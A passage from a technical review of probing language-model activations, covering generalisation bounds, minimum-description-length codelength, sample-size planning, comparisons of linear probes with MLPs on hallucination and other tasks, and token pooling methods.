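Hai and Li also derived a general limit on how far a linear probe's error on new data can exceed its error on the training data. Their measure of training error partly counts examples that are on the right side of the boundary but close to it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess is at most

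2Λρ/√n + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

where Λ is the greatest length allowed for the weight vector and ρ is the radius of a ball that contains the activations. Both terms shrink with √n, so halving the limit takes four times as many examples. The number of coordinates does not appear in the formula, which again suggests that a constraint on the weights can make up for a high dimension.

They also proved that no fitting method can beat this rate in every case. For any method, there are data on which the expected excess error over the best classifier is at least a constant times √(k/n), where k is the number of dimensions in which the activations vary. They estimated k at about 4 to 7 on their own test sentences, for models whose activations have at least 768 coordinates. Those sentences came from a small set of templates, though, and ordinary text probably varies in more ways.

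In experiments with real probes, the difference between training and test AUROC shrank much more slowly than the square-root law suggests. It fell roughly as n to the power −0.09, so four times the data removed only about 12% of it. The formula assumes a fixed limit on the length of the weight vector, but these probes could use longer weight vectors when they had fewer examples, and they fitted the training data almost perfectly. With a penalty 100 times stronger, the power was between −0.29 and −0.37, so four times the data removed 33% to 40% of the difference. A small sample also inflates the training score, so this difference is not the estimation gap itself. Still, the results suggest that it is risky to assume a square-root curve, as the invented table does, when planning how much data to collect.

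### Codelength, a sum over the learning curve

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a score that accounts for the whole learning curve. In its setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The score, called the online codelength, is the number of bits needed to send all the labels in the following way.

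1. The sender transmits a small first block, 0.1% of the labels, without any probe. With K possible labels, each costs log₂K bits.
2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses this probe to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and about 0.014 bits for p = 0.99.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. The blocks roughly double in size until all the labels have been sent.

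If t₁ is the size of the first block, the total is

L = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ p(label | activation),

where the sum runs over all later labels, each scored by a probe trained only on earlier blocks. A probe that learns from few examples saves bits early, and one that ends up accurate saves bits late. Codelength therefore measures the need for data and the final quality together.

Voita and Titov used it to compare two tasks on ELMo, the language model from the conditional-probing experiments. One was to predict each word's part of speech. The other, a control task, assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, an MLP was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on parts of speech (93.7%). But the codelength was 302,000 bits for the random tags and only 173,000 for parts of speech, because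 the MLP needed far more examples to memorise the tags.

Codelength was also more stable than accuracy across random seeds. In a blog post on the method, Voita (2020) gives part-of-speech accuracies for ELMo's two context layers with two seeds. Accuracy was higher on the first layer with one seed (97.48% vs. 97.31%) and on the second layer with the other (97.48% vs. 97.38%). Codelength ranked the layers in the same order with both seeds.

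Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that codelength, which combines two quantities in one number, depends on the size of the dataset, so a larger dataset can reverse a ranking. Suppose that every label takes 1 bit to encode until the probe has learned the task. On layer A, the probe learns the task after 100 examples, and each later label takes 0.5 bits. On layer B, it needs 1,000 examples, and each later label takes 0.1 bits.

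| Labels sent | Codelength, layer A | Codelength, layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 550 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 5,050 bits | 1,900 bits |

Layer A looks better on the small dataset and layer B on the large one, although neither layer has changed.

Whitney and colleagues suggest choosing a target loss and counting the examples needed to reach it. For a target of 0.6 bits per label, layer A needs 100 examples and layer B needs 1,000. For a target of 0.2 bits, B still needs 1,000, but A never reaches it. They also propose adding up the loss above the target over the whole learning curve. With a target of 0.2 bits, this total is 1,000 × 0.8 = 800 bits for layer B and grows without limit for layer A.

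Both measures require enough data for a probe to reach the target. If no probe reaches it, the researcher learns that the dataset is too small to decide, whereas accuracy and codelength would still produce a ranking.

### A sizing rule with a miscounted exponent

Zhu and colleagues tried to calculate in advance how many examples are needed to compare two setups, such as two language models or two types of probe. The researcher measures the difference in accuracy between the setups on a small pilot dataset, then looks for a training set large enough to bring each probe within half that difference of the best accuracy its family can reach. If both probes are that close, their ranking cannot reverse.

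The calculation uses a textbook bound for a family that contains a finite number F of classifiers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier that fits n training examples best has an accuracy within

√(2 ln(2F/δ) / n)

of the family's best. Zhu and colleagues set δ to 10⁻⁸. A logistic regression on D coordinates has D + 1 weights, and a computer that stores each as a 32-bit number allows 2³² values per weight. They therefore set F = 2³² × (D + 1).

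For D = 4,096, ln(2F/δ) is about 49.6. With 65,536 examples, the bound is √(99.2/65,536) ≈ 0.039. A margin of 0.05 requires 99.2/0.05² ≈ 40,000 examples. These match the published figures.

But the count of classifiers is wrong. Two weights with three possible values each allow 3² = 9 combinations, not 3 × 2 = 6. In the same way, D + 1 weights with 2³² values each allow

F = (2³²)^(D+1)

classifiers. The logarithm rises from about 50 to about 91,000. With 65,536 examples the bound becomes 1.67, which is vacuous because two accuracies can never differ by more than 1. A margin of 0.05 would require about 73 million examples.

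The correction means only that the 40,000 figure has no theoretical support, not that probes need 73 million examples. The bound covers the worst case over every classifier the computer can represent, and it ignores penalties and the structure of the activations.

Zhu and colleagues also ran simulations that do not depend on the bound. They repeatedly drew test examples and checked how often McNemar's test, a standard significance test, found a difference between two fitted probes. This share is called the power, and researchers usually aim for at least 0.8. The training sets were always four times the size of the test sets.

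| Comparison | Typical accuracy difference | Test examples that gave enough power |
|---|---|---|
| BERT against BERT further trained on scrambled text, detecting swapped words | 0.13 | 256 |
| Logistic regression against an MLP, predicting sentence length | 0.03 | 3,072 |
| BERT against simple word vectors, predicting tense | 0.03 | 4,096 |
| Logistic regression against an MLP, detecting swapped words | 0.01 | More than 16,384 |

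As a rule of thumb from the simulations, confirming a difference of a few percentage points takes thousands of test examples, and confirming a difference of one point takes more than 16,000. The sizing formula gave far higher numbers. For comparing BERT with word vectors, it recommended between about 158,000 and 4.6 million training examples, depending on the pilot run, while about 16,000 were enough in the simulation. Zhu and colleagues attribute such variation to pilot runs in which the optimisation had partly failed.

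Statistical power is the chance of detecting a difference between two fitted probes, and it applies only to the training size tested. In the invented learning curves, with a large test set we could establish that the MLP is worse at 300 examples, but we still wouldn't know which probe is better at 30,000.

### Detecting any signal at all

The same distinction between training and test examples applies to the question of whether a probe beats chance. Hai and Li worked out how many test examples this takes. If a probe's scores are unrelated to the labels, its AUROC on n₁ positive and n₀ negative examples averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of

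√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₀)).

With 150 examples of each class, the standard error of a chance-level probe's AUROC is 0.033. A test with a 5% false positive rate then requires an AUROC of at least 0.555. A probe needs a true AUROC of about 0.583 to pass this test 80% of the time.

In a bias audit like the one described earlier, only a share a of the texts contains a clue to the demographic group. Even if the clues are perfectly readable, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.5 + a(2 − a)/2. With 300 test texts, at least 8.7% must contain a clue for the audit to have an 80% chance of success. At 5.7%, the chance is only about half. If 2% contain a clue, the audit needs around 5,300 test texts for an 80% chance, and finding nothing with a smaller sample reveals very little about the model.

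These figures assume that the auditor already has the best possible probe. In simulations where the probe also had to learn from the data, the share of texts with clues had to be 2 to 2.5 times larger for detection to be equally likely.

Cross-validation trains and tests on different parts of the same data in turn, so its scores are not fully independent. In Hai and Li's tests on pure noise, this raised the standard deviation by 17% to 31%. They allowed for it by multiplying the standard deviation by 1.4, which roughly doubles the number of examples required. Treating five random re-splits of one dataset as five separate experiments was much worse, producing false alarms in 22% to 37% of cases instead of the intended 5%.

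### What 300 examples cost on real models

When the clues themselves are only partly readable, the ceiling is lower still. If the centres of the two groups are s standard deviations apart in texts with a clue, and texts without one lie halfway between them, Hai and Li proved that the highest AUROC is

a²Φ(s/√2) + 2a(1 − a)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − a)²/2,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The three terms cover pairs in which both texts, one text or neither text has a clue. With a = 0.3 and s = 2, the result is 0.65. They call this the purity law. Under its assumptions it caps every probe, linear or not, because the best possible classifier ranks the texts by a weighted sum of their coordinates.

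Hai and Li trained logistic regression on activations from six language models to detect gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence contained a clue, the AUROC was 1.000 in all 24 cases. With 300 sentences, 30% of which contained a clue, it was between 0.67 and 0.73. The law caps the AUROC for these models at about 0.755, so about 0.245 of the shortfall from a perfect score is missing information that no decoder or extra training data can recover. The probes fell another 0.03 to 0.08 below the cap, which Hai and Li attribute to the small training set.

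They then compared logistic regression with two nonlinear probes, a kernel support vector machine and an MLP with one hidden layer, again using 300 sentences. The comparison covered 72 combinations of model, demographic attribute and share of sentences with a clue.

| Probe | Median AUROC relative to linear | Settings where it beat linear by more than 0.005 | Settings where it detected a signal |
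|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | – | – | 69 of 72 |
| Kernel | −0.068 | 0 of 72 | 46 of 72 |
| MLP | −0.015 | 4 of 72 | 53 of 72 |

In an audit of this size, switching to a nonlinear probe would usually have made the result worse. In 23 settings, the kernel probe would have missed a signal that a linear probe could find. The MLP did better than the linear probe in only four settings, by at most 0.035. All four had clues in 30% of sentences, and three were on BERT, the model whose linear probes had fallen furthest below the cap.

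The comparison is weaker evidence about the activations. In a third of the settings, every sentence contained a clue and the linear probe scored 1.000, so a nonlinear probe could not score higher. In the others, a nonlinear probe could gain little because of the purity law. A target with a strong nonlinear component could give a different result even at 300 examples.

### From 2 to 1,024 examples on 113 tasks

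Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes with little training data on a much wider range of tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows logically from another. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B with 20 training-set sizes, from 2 examples to 1,024. Even the largest set has less than one example for every three of the model's 3,584 coordinates.

Their five baseline families were logistic regression with a ridge-type penalty, logistic regression on a few principal components (the directions in which activations vary most), nearest neighbours, boosted trees and MLPs. They tried ten settings for each family. With the most training data, logistic regression most often had the highest test AUROC.

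They also tried reducing the number of dimensions with a sparse autoencoder, many of whose features seem to match recognisable concepts. They picked the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on only those. Kantamneni and Engels expected this to help when data are scarce. The autoencoder loses some of the information in the activation, but learning 16 meaningful weights should take far fewer examples than learning 3,584.

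The team used validation scores to choose the best probe for each task, first from the five baselines alone and then from the baselines plus the autoencoder probes. Adding the autoencoder probes did not improve average test AUROC at any training size, either on the first model or on a second, Llama-3.1-8B. This may be because a well-tuned penalty already lowers the effective number of parameters without discarding anything beforehand.

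Results from the smallest training sets are hard to interpret because several probes often tied with perfect validation scores. The team always chose an autoencoder probe in these ties, so choosing it often at small sizes doesn't show that it was better. With two or three examples they had to choose settings by the training score, and with 4 to 128 they used cross-validation.

With more than 128 examples, they set aside a fifth of the data for validation. A dataset of 200 examples therefore has 40 for validation, and if these are evenly split between the classes, the AUROC of an uninformative probe has a standard deviation of 0.09. The standard deviation is smaller for accurate probes, but the researcher chooses among 50 combinations of probe family and settings, and some will score well by luck. A small dataset therefore makes it harder to fit a flexible probe and to find out whether one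 is the right choice.

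## Does a nonlinear decoder close the gap, or does more data?

Kantamneni and colleagues varied both the type of probe and the amount of data, but they used at most 1,024 examples, too few to show how well a nonlinear probe performs with abundant data. Experiments with more data disagree, most sharply over probes that detect a model's factual errors. Lee and colleagues, whose hallucination probes are discussed above, argue that complex probes mostly compensate for poorly estimated covariances. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained probes on up to 1.2 million examples and still found that MLPs performed much better than linear probes.

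### The case for a single direction

Lee and colleagues describe the difference between factual and hallucinated answers as a mean shift, meaning that the two classes differ mainly in their average activation. Their best-known figure is that linear discriminant analysis (LDA) with a shrunken covariance closes 73% of the gap between difference of means and penalised logistic regression. With the AUROCs given earlier, this is (0.920 − 0.834)/(0.952 − 0.834) = 73%. All three probes are linear, so the figure measures how much a crude linear probe gains from a good covariance estimate, not how much a nonlinear decoder would add.

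They also removed the mean-shift direction from the activations, and the AUROC fell to 0.499. A linear probe would fail this way on any dataset, because the removal gives both classes the same average in the training data, and the best weights for LDA or logistic regression are then all zero. The drop therefore doesn't prove that the whole signal lies along one direction, since a nonlinear signal could survive the removal without affecting the result.

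A direct comparison gives better evidence. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, an MLP with 256 hidden units had an AUROC within 0.002 of the logistic regression's. The two could still tie despite a nonlinear signal if the MLP's extra flexibility made it harder to fit and this cancelled the gain. That seems unlikely here, because the training sets ranged from about 3,300 to 16,000 examples and the MLP did no better than the logistic regression even on the largest.

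The same paper shows how easily tuning can reverse such a comparison. On chat-trained versions of the models, logistic regression scored 0.935 with scikit-learn's default penalty, and an MLP scored 0.950. With a penalty 1,000 times stronger, logistic regression scored 0.957. Under the default penalty alone, the MLP's higher score would have looked like evidence of a nonlinear signal.

These results apply to ready-made answers that came with the datasets. A probe on those answers reached an AUROC of 0.943, but when Lee and colleagues applied the mean-shift direction to answers a model had written itself, the AUROC was 0.477. The directions for the two kinds of answer were almost at right angles to each other.

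### The case for a nonlinear signal

Bhandari and colleagues used answers the models wrote themselves. They took 20,000 training questions from TriviaQA and sampled 32 answers to each from three chat models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. A text-matching program marked each answer right or wrong. They then appended the word "True" or "False" to the answer and recorded the activation at that word. The probe's task was to predict whether the appended word was correct.

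| Answer | Appended word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Right | True | Agree |
| Right | False | Disagree |
| Wrong | True | Disagree |
| Wrong | False | Agree |

The four cases were equally common in training. Neither the answer nor the appended word predicts the label on its own, so a probe can't succeed just by relying on a pattern such as short answers being right more often.

This produced 643,000 training examples for Gemma and 1.22 million each for Llama and Qwen, or 280 to 600 per coordinate. The MLP had three hidden layers. The next table compares its AUROC with that of the best of three linear probes (LDA, logistic regression and difference of means). All the probes trained only on TriviaQA, so the other two columns measure transfer to new datasets.

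| Model | TriviaQA: MLP / linear | HaluEval: MLP / linear | PopQA: MLP / linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.759 / 0.711 | 0.745 / 0.703 | 0.653 / 0.558 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.687 / 0.610 | 0.710 / 0.633 | 0.678 / 0.661 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.732 / 0.632 | 0.678 / 0.671 | 0.573 / 0.672 |

On TriviaQA, the MLP leads by 0.05 to 0.10. It also leads in five of the six transfer tests, though only narrowly in two. With the 1,420 examples in Llama's PopQA test, an uninformative probe's AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.015, so a lead of 0.016 is weak evidence that the MLP is better.

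For Qwen on PopQA, all three linear probes beat the MLP. The difference of means did best, scoring 0.672, although it scored only 0.541 on the TriviaQA validation questions. Bhandari and colleagues note that PopQA's questions are about obscure people and things with ambiguous names, so the models often asked which one was meant. The matching program marked these replies as wrong. They made up 15.6% of Qwen's replies on PopQA, compared with about 1% on TriviaQA. But they made up 21.7% of Llama's, and Llama's MLP did not fall behind the linear probes, so the mislabelled replies can't fully explain why Qwen's did.

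### Does a bad covariance explain the lead?

Bhandari and colleagues tested Lee's explanation. They had first fitted LDA for Llama and Qwen on random samples of 20,000 examples. Switching to the full training set raised LDA's TriviaQA AUROC from 0.557 to 0.610 for Llama and from 0.599 to 0.632 for Qwen. This closed 41% of the gap to the MLP for Llama and 25% for Qwen. Shrinking the covariance as well changed the TriviaQA AUROC by 0.007 for Llama and by less than 0.001 for the other two models.

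The 280 to 600 examples per coordinate are not all independent. The million examples come from 20,000 questions, about 61 per question, and many examples from the same question are near-copies. For anything that varies only between questions, such as the topic, the probe has 20,000 independent observations, or 7 to 10 per coordinate.

This weakens one of the paper's two arguments about shrinkage. The Ledoit–Wolf formula, which calculates how much to shrink, gave a value near zero, but it assumes independent examples. The other argument holds up better. The team also chose the amount of shrinkage by validation score on questions the probe had not seen, and no stronger setting won by a clear margin, as one should have if noise from having too few questions had been ruining the covariance.

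The linear baselines may also understate what a linear probe can do. In Lee's experiments, penalised logistic regression beat LDA by 0.032. In Bhandari's, it trailed LDA by 0.03 to 0.04 on the validation questions, even though both probes had the full training set. Two linear probes with this much data usually score about the same, so the logistic regression may have stopped training before it reached its best weights. Even the LDA scores may be lower than the best linear probe could reach.

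### How the label can create the nonlinearity

The agreement label is an XOR of two facts, so a linear probe cannot decode it when the activations store those facts along separate directions. A nonlinear probe can therefore outperform a linear one on this label even if the model represents correctness linearly.

Let t be 1 when the appended word is "True" and −1 when it is "False". Suppose one direction in the activations gives t and another gives s, a noisy measurement of whether the answer is right, positive for right and negative for wrong. If s is equally noisy on both sides, the product s·t ranks agreeing examples above disagreeing ones exactly as well as s ranks right answers above wrong ones. An MLP that learns to multiply s and t can then score 0.76 on agreement even if the activations contain only t and a linear correctness signal with an AUROC of 0.76.

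The linear probes scored well above chance, so the models' own layers must have partly combined the two facts by the appended word. The MLP may only be completing that combination.

Multiplication also brings back the shortcuts that the balanced design was supposed to remove. Suppose 70% of short answers are right and 70% of long ones are wrong. The rule "agree if a short answer comes with True or a long one with False" is right 70% of the time, without using anything the model has learned about which answers are correct. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't checked whether their MLPs use a rule like this.

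One of their results is evidence against the simplest version of that worry. They also trained MLPs on right-or-wrong labels, using the activation at the end of the answer. If these MLPs and the agreement MLPs relied on the same surface cues, they should transfer equally badly. Instead, the agreement MLPs transferred better in five of six tests, by as much as 0.11 for Gemma on PopQA. But the two kinds also use activations from different tokens, which could account for the better transfer. A model that has just read "True" after an answer may assess the answer in a way that it had not one token earlier.

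The paper does not compare linear probes with MLPs on plain correctness. It plots validation curves for linear probes trained on right-or-wrong labels but gives no table of their scores, and for Llama and Qwen, the LDA in that plot used only 20,000 examples.

The existing activations would be enough to settle this. Among examples that end in "True", agreement and correctness are the same, and among those that end in "False" they are opposites. Fitting a separate linear probe to each group removes the XOR, just as fitting separate probes for black's and white's turns does in Othello. If the two linear probes together match the MLP, the nonlinearity came from the label. If the MLP still does better within each group, correctness itself has a nonlinear component.

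Bhandari and colleagues also tested how many dimensions the signal needs by retraining the MLP on only the directions in which Gemma's activations are largest. With 64 of the 2,304 directions, the MLP retained 85% of its above-chance score on TriviaQA but only 56% on PopQA, where it needed about 256 to match its original score. These results are consistent with a single correctness direction, since one direction can be a mixture of all 2,304. In Lee's data the mean shift accounted for less than 3% of the total variance, so discarding the smaller directions can discard part of that shift.

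### Plain labels and generated answers

Lee's and Bhandari's experiments differ in both the label and who wrote the answers. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, used model-written answers with a plain label, whether the answer matched the reference. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 5,674 questions about short passages in English, Hindi or a mixture of the two. MLPs rarely improved much on logistic regression. Singh cites a similar result from Aiersilan (2026), whose MLPs seldom gained more than 0.01 in AUROC. Singh's result makes it less likely that model-written answers alone explain Bhandari's, although reading an answer from a passage is easier than recalling a fact.

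In a few of Singh's tests, the MLP did far worse than the linear probe. The largest drops were on Mistral, which gave faithful answers to under 1% of the Hindi and mixed-language questions, or at most 22 of the 2,242 in each set. When one class is rare, the number of examples in that class limits a probe more than the total number does.

Lee and colleagues, however, mention a 2025 study by Liang and Wang in which MLPs beat linear probes at detecting hallucinations token by token in free text. They attribute this result to the different task, but no one has tested that explanation by running both tasks on the same activations.

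The results for grammar are similar to Singh's. *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* (Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023) covers 247 tasks in 42 languages, such as reading a verb's tense or a noun's case, each with 2,000 training sentences. Accuracy rose with more training data, but linear probes and MLPs differed by less than 0.25 percentage points on average. That average can hide a few tasks where the MLP was much better.

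### From 565 examples to 15,384

Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026), in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, come closer to showing that whether a linear or nonlinear probe does better depends on sample size. They recorded activations from six models on school mathematics problems. One task, with 565 examples, was to identify which of 23 misconceptions led to a wrong answer. The other, with 15,384 examples, was to identify which of 25 concepts a problem tests. For each task they compared logistic regression with an MLP twice per model, once with only the question as input and once with the question and an answer.

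The score is macro-F1, which combines a probe's false alarms and misses for each category, then averages over categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones. A perfect probe scores 1.

| Task | Examples | Different questions | Comparisons the MLP won | MLP minus linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconception | 565 | 391 | 1 of 12 | −0.024 to +0.012 |
| Concept | 15,384 | 3,846 | 12 of 12 | +0.007 to +0.032 |

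This reversal matches the invented learning curves, but the two rows differ in target as well as sample size. Concepts are much easier to read than misconceptions, with linear scores of 0.73 to 0.80 compared with 0.31 to 0.39 for misconceptions. The choice of target could favour the MLP at any sample size.

The larger dataset also contains duplicates. Each problem supplies four examples, one for each wrong answer, and all four have the same concept label. When the input is only the question, they also have identical activations, so the probe gets only 3,846 distinct ones. The MLP still did better in all six question-only comparisons. If sample size explains its advantage, a few thousand different questions were enough.

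Tuning could account for a difference this small. Kavuri and colleagues used the default penalty for logistic regression throughout and trained every MLP for 20 passes through the data. In Lee's experiments, replacing the default penalty raised AUROC by 0.022 and changed which probe scored higher. Kavuri's MLPs led by an average of 0.022 in macro-F1. AUROC and macro-F1 aren't on the same scale, but it would be unsafe to attribute the lead to nonlinear signal without tuning the linear probe. Repeating the concept task on random subsets of the questions, from a few hundred upwards, would show whether the MLP's lead grows with the amount of data.

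### Essays on unfamiliar topics

A large training set doesn't guarantee that the MLP outperforms the linear probe. In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used probes to predict the marks that human raters gave student essays. The essays answered eight assignments, and each probe was trained on seven of them and tested on the remaining one. They measured agreement between predicted and human marks with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

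| Model | Ridge regression | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.654 | 0.554 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.631 | 0.500 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.652 | 0.587 |

Ridge regression performed best on all three models. For Llama-2, each probe read the output of a single attention head. That output has only 128 coordinates, so a modest number of essays per coordinate is easy to reach. Chi and colleagues had enough essays to train the MLP in batches of 2,048.

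The MLP did worse than ridge regression mainly on certain marks. On Qwen, it nearly matched ridge regression for the overall mark (0.689 compared with 0.709) and for content (0.639 compared with 0.649), which all eight assignments have. For organisation, which only four assignments have, it scored 0.296 compared with 0.590. With only three assignments to learn from, a flexible probe can pick up patterns that don't hold for other assignments. The number of assignments may therefore matter more here than the number of essays.

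Two weaknesses in the design limit what we can conclude from this result. Chi and colleagues used fixed settings for the MLP and reported scores from the attention head that did best on the test essays, which inflates the scores of both probes. The experiment also measured transfer to a new assignment, so an MLP could do better than ridge regression on new essays from familiar assignments and still do worse here.

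### When fitting misses a decoder that exists

A linear probe can also fall short when a better linear probe exists, even with training data that is plentiful by ordinary standards. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) showed this in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, using small networks for which they already knew a good linear decoder.

Each input to a network contained a few active features out of a long list, and the network had to identify them. Its single hidden layer had half or a quarter as many neurons as there were features, so the features had to share neurons. The output layer computed a weighted sum of the hidden activations for each feature, and a threshold turned each sum into a yes or no for whether that feature was active.

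The team then trained linear probes on the same hidden activations to do the same job. They fitted 18 versions, each with six penalty strengths. The versions differed in the training objective, in how the threshold was chosen and in whether the probe read the activations before or after the hidden layer's nonlinear step. The fair comparison used the activations after that step, because the network's output layer reads those too. That layer is one of the possible linear probes on these activations, so the best linear probe must do at least as well as the network.

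The fitted probes did worse than the network itself. With 400 neurons, the network could reliably identify all the active features in inputs with two more active features than the probe could handle. The network's own output weights also scored higher than the selected probe on the validation inputs used to choose that probe. This was true in all 80 trained networks that had at least 100 neurons and had learned a usable code. The difference grew from 0.022 with 100 neurons to 0.072 with 400, on a scale from 0 to 1.

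A control rules out a bias in the test towards the network's weights. In 90 networks with a random, untrained hidden layer, the fitted probe always beat the standard linear readout for that layer, by about 0.2. So the fitting procedure could find good weights for a random code, even though it missed better weights than the ones it found for a trained code.

Borobia and colleagues call this a failure of search. They say the optimiser and the range of penalties may have been too coarse, or the training objectives may favour different weights from those that identify every feature correctly. To find out which, they suggest restarting the fit from the network's own weights. If the fit stays there, the search was too coarse, and if it moves to weights that score worse, the objective is the problem.

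A third possible cause is estimation error from too little training data. With 400 neurons, the probe has to fit 401 weights for each feature, and only a small share of the 8,192 training inputs contain any given feature. Too little data would also move the fit away from the network's weights, so telling the last two causes apart would require repeating the restart with more inputs.

In a typical probing study, no one knows a good linear decoder beforehand. A researcher who saw one of these networks outperform a linear probe of its hidden layer would therefore probably conclude, wrongly, that the layer stores the information nonlinearly. These networks are tiny compared with a language model, so the size of the probe's shortfall may not carry over to language models.

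Researchers can run a similar check at a language model's last layer, where the unembedding weights are a known linear decoder for the choice between two next tokens. They can train a probe to predict that choice from a few thousand activations and compare it with those weights. The approximation gap is zero, so any shortfall must come from the fitting or the sample.

### Crossing decoders with sample sizes

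An experiment has to vary both the decoder's complexity and the training set's size, on the same target and activations, to distinguish a decoder that is too simple from a training set that is too small. The problems in the studies above suggest the following design.

1. Split the data by question (or by assignment, author or whatever else groups the examples), so that no group appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. Otherwise a flexible probe can score well by recognising the question. Keep the same test set throughout, with several thousand examples if differences of a few percentage points matter.
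2. Draw nested training sets with 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 groups, as far as the data go. Equal steps on a logarithmic scale show a levelling-off more clearly than equal steps in the number of examples. Repeat the draw at least five times at the small sizes, where luck matters most. Vary the number of examples per group separately.
3. At each size, fit penalised logistic or ridge regression, an MLP and at least one other nonlinear method. Give each the same number of tuning trials, and include penalties strong enough that the score starts to fall again.
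4. Refit the text-only floor at every size. Garg estimates floors from the probe's own training data, which means that the floor rises with the sample too. Comparing a probe trained on 300 examples with a floor from 30,000 would make the activations look less useful than they are.
5. Plant a nonlinear signal of known strength, and run the whole procedure on it.

The last step makes a negative result informative. It needs no change to the model, because the researcher can keep the real activations and invent a target for them. Let L be a weighted sum of the coordinates. Let N be the product of two other weighted sums, after subtracting whatever part of it a linear probe could predict. Let E be random noise. With all three scaled to a variance of 1 and uncorrelated with one another,

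y = √0.5·L + √0.1·N + √0.4·E.

For the planted target y, the best linear probe has an R² of 0.5, and the best decoder of any kind has 0.6. If the MLP can't beat the linear probe on y with 3,000 examples, then a tie on the real target with the same number doesn't rule out a nonlinear signal that would add 0.1 to R². It is worth planting one signal in directions where the activations vary a lot and another where they vary little, because penalties tend to erase the second kind.

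The results can then be read as follows.

| Linear curve | MLP curve | Planted signal | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still rising | Any | Any | The linear probe needs more examples |
| Level | Level and higher | Found | The activations contain nonlinear signal |
| Level | Still rising, not yet higher | Not found | Undecided without more examples |
| Level | Level and equal | Found | Little nonlinear signal of the planted kind |
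| Level | Level and lower | Not found | The MLP's training has failed |

The last row holds because an MLP can imitate a linear probe almost perfectly, so with enough data it should not end up performing worse than one. In the fourth row, a remaining gap to the ceiling suggests that the missing information is at a different layer or token position, or is encoded by a kind of nonlinearity unlike the planted product.

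Bhandari's data would suit this design well. A researcher would run it once on the agreement label and once on correctness using only the examples that end in "True", each time with training sets of 300 to 20,000 questions. If the XOR label explains the MLP's lead, the lead should appear on agreement and be close to zero on correctness at every size. If correctness itself has a nonlinear component, the MLP should outperform the linear probe on both labels as the number of questions grows.

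## Which decoder choices matter besides linearity?

Training each type of probe at each sample size isolates the effect of linearity only if the probes are otherwise alike. They can also differ in which tokens and layers they use and in how well they were tuned. Any of these differences can change a score by more than the few points that usually separate a linear probe from an MLP.

### From many tokens to one score

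A text of n tokens has n activations at each layer, but a detector needs one score for the whole text. Suppose a linear probe gives token j, with activation xⱼ, the score sⱼ = w·xⱼ + b. There are four common ways to combine, or pool, these scores:

- Last-token pooling uses only the final score, sₙ.
- Mean pooling averages all the scores.
- Max pooling takes the highest score.
- Attention pooling takes a weighted average in which the weight of token j is exp(q·xⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(q·xₖ) over all tokens k. Training finds the vector q together with w, so the probe learns which tokens to favour.

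Mean pooling leaves the probe linear, because averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation. Max and attention pooling make the probe nonlinear over the text as a whole, even though each token's score is still a weighted sum.

Suppose each text has 1,000 tokens, and the scores of uninformative tokens are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In each positive text, one token's score averages 6 instead. This raises the text's mean score by only 0.006, while the mean varies by about 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.032 from text to text. Max pooling works better here because the highest of 1,000 uninformative scores is usually around 3.2, so a token that scores about 6 almost always stands out. If the evidence instead raises every token's score by 0.1, mean pooling works better.

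| Evidence in positive texts | AUROC, mean pooling | AUROC, max pooling |
|---|---|---|
| One token raised by 6 | 0.55 | above 0.99 |
| All 1,000 tokens raised by 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.58 |

Max pooling produces more false alarms on longer texts. About three in 100,000 uninformative tokens score above a threshold of 4, so the chance of a false alarm is 3% for a neutral text of 1,000 tokens and 96% for one of 100,000 tokens.

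### Pooling on real text

In real texts, too, how well a pooling method works depends on where the evidence is. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B with last-token, mean and attention pooling. One task was to recognise high-stakes conversations, which can depend on the whole conversation. On conversations unlike the training data, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.774 with mean pooling and 0.755 with attention, while both last-token probes scored about 0.69.

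The order reversed for sycophancy, which here meant agreeing with a user's false claim. The replies followed a template and differed mainly in the last word or so. A last-token probe did best, with an AUROC of 0.879, and the mean-pooled probes did worst. Attention pooling stayed close to the top because it could learn to give more weight to the word that mattered. Bajwa and Poesio did not check whether their probes detected sycophancy specifically or agreement with the user in general, but that doubt applies to all three pooling rules.

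The last token's activation almost always identifies the whole prompt, but it may not encode the relevant fact in a form that a linear probe can read. Activations at earlier positions reflect less of the text. In *Monkey Jump* (2026), linear probes identified which task a text came from with 82% to 90% accuracy at the final token and 47% to 57% at the thirtieth token from the end.

*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts and three models, keeping the texts, layer and fitting method fixed. Most passages had 300 to 500 tokens. A "hierarchical" rule based on windows of tokens had the best average AUROC, 0.780. Mean pooling scored 0.770, the last token 0.764 and max pooling 0.748. The first token, whose activation can't depend on the rest of the passage, scored 0.50.

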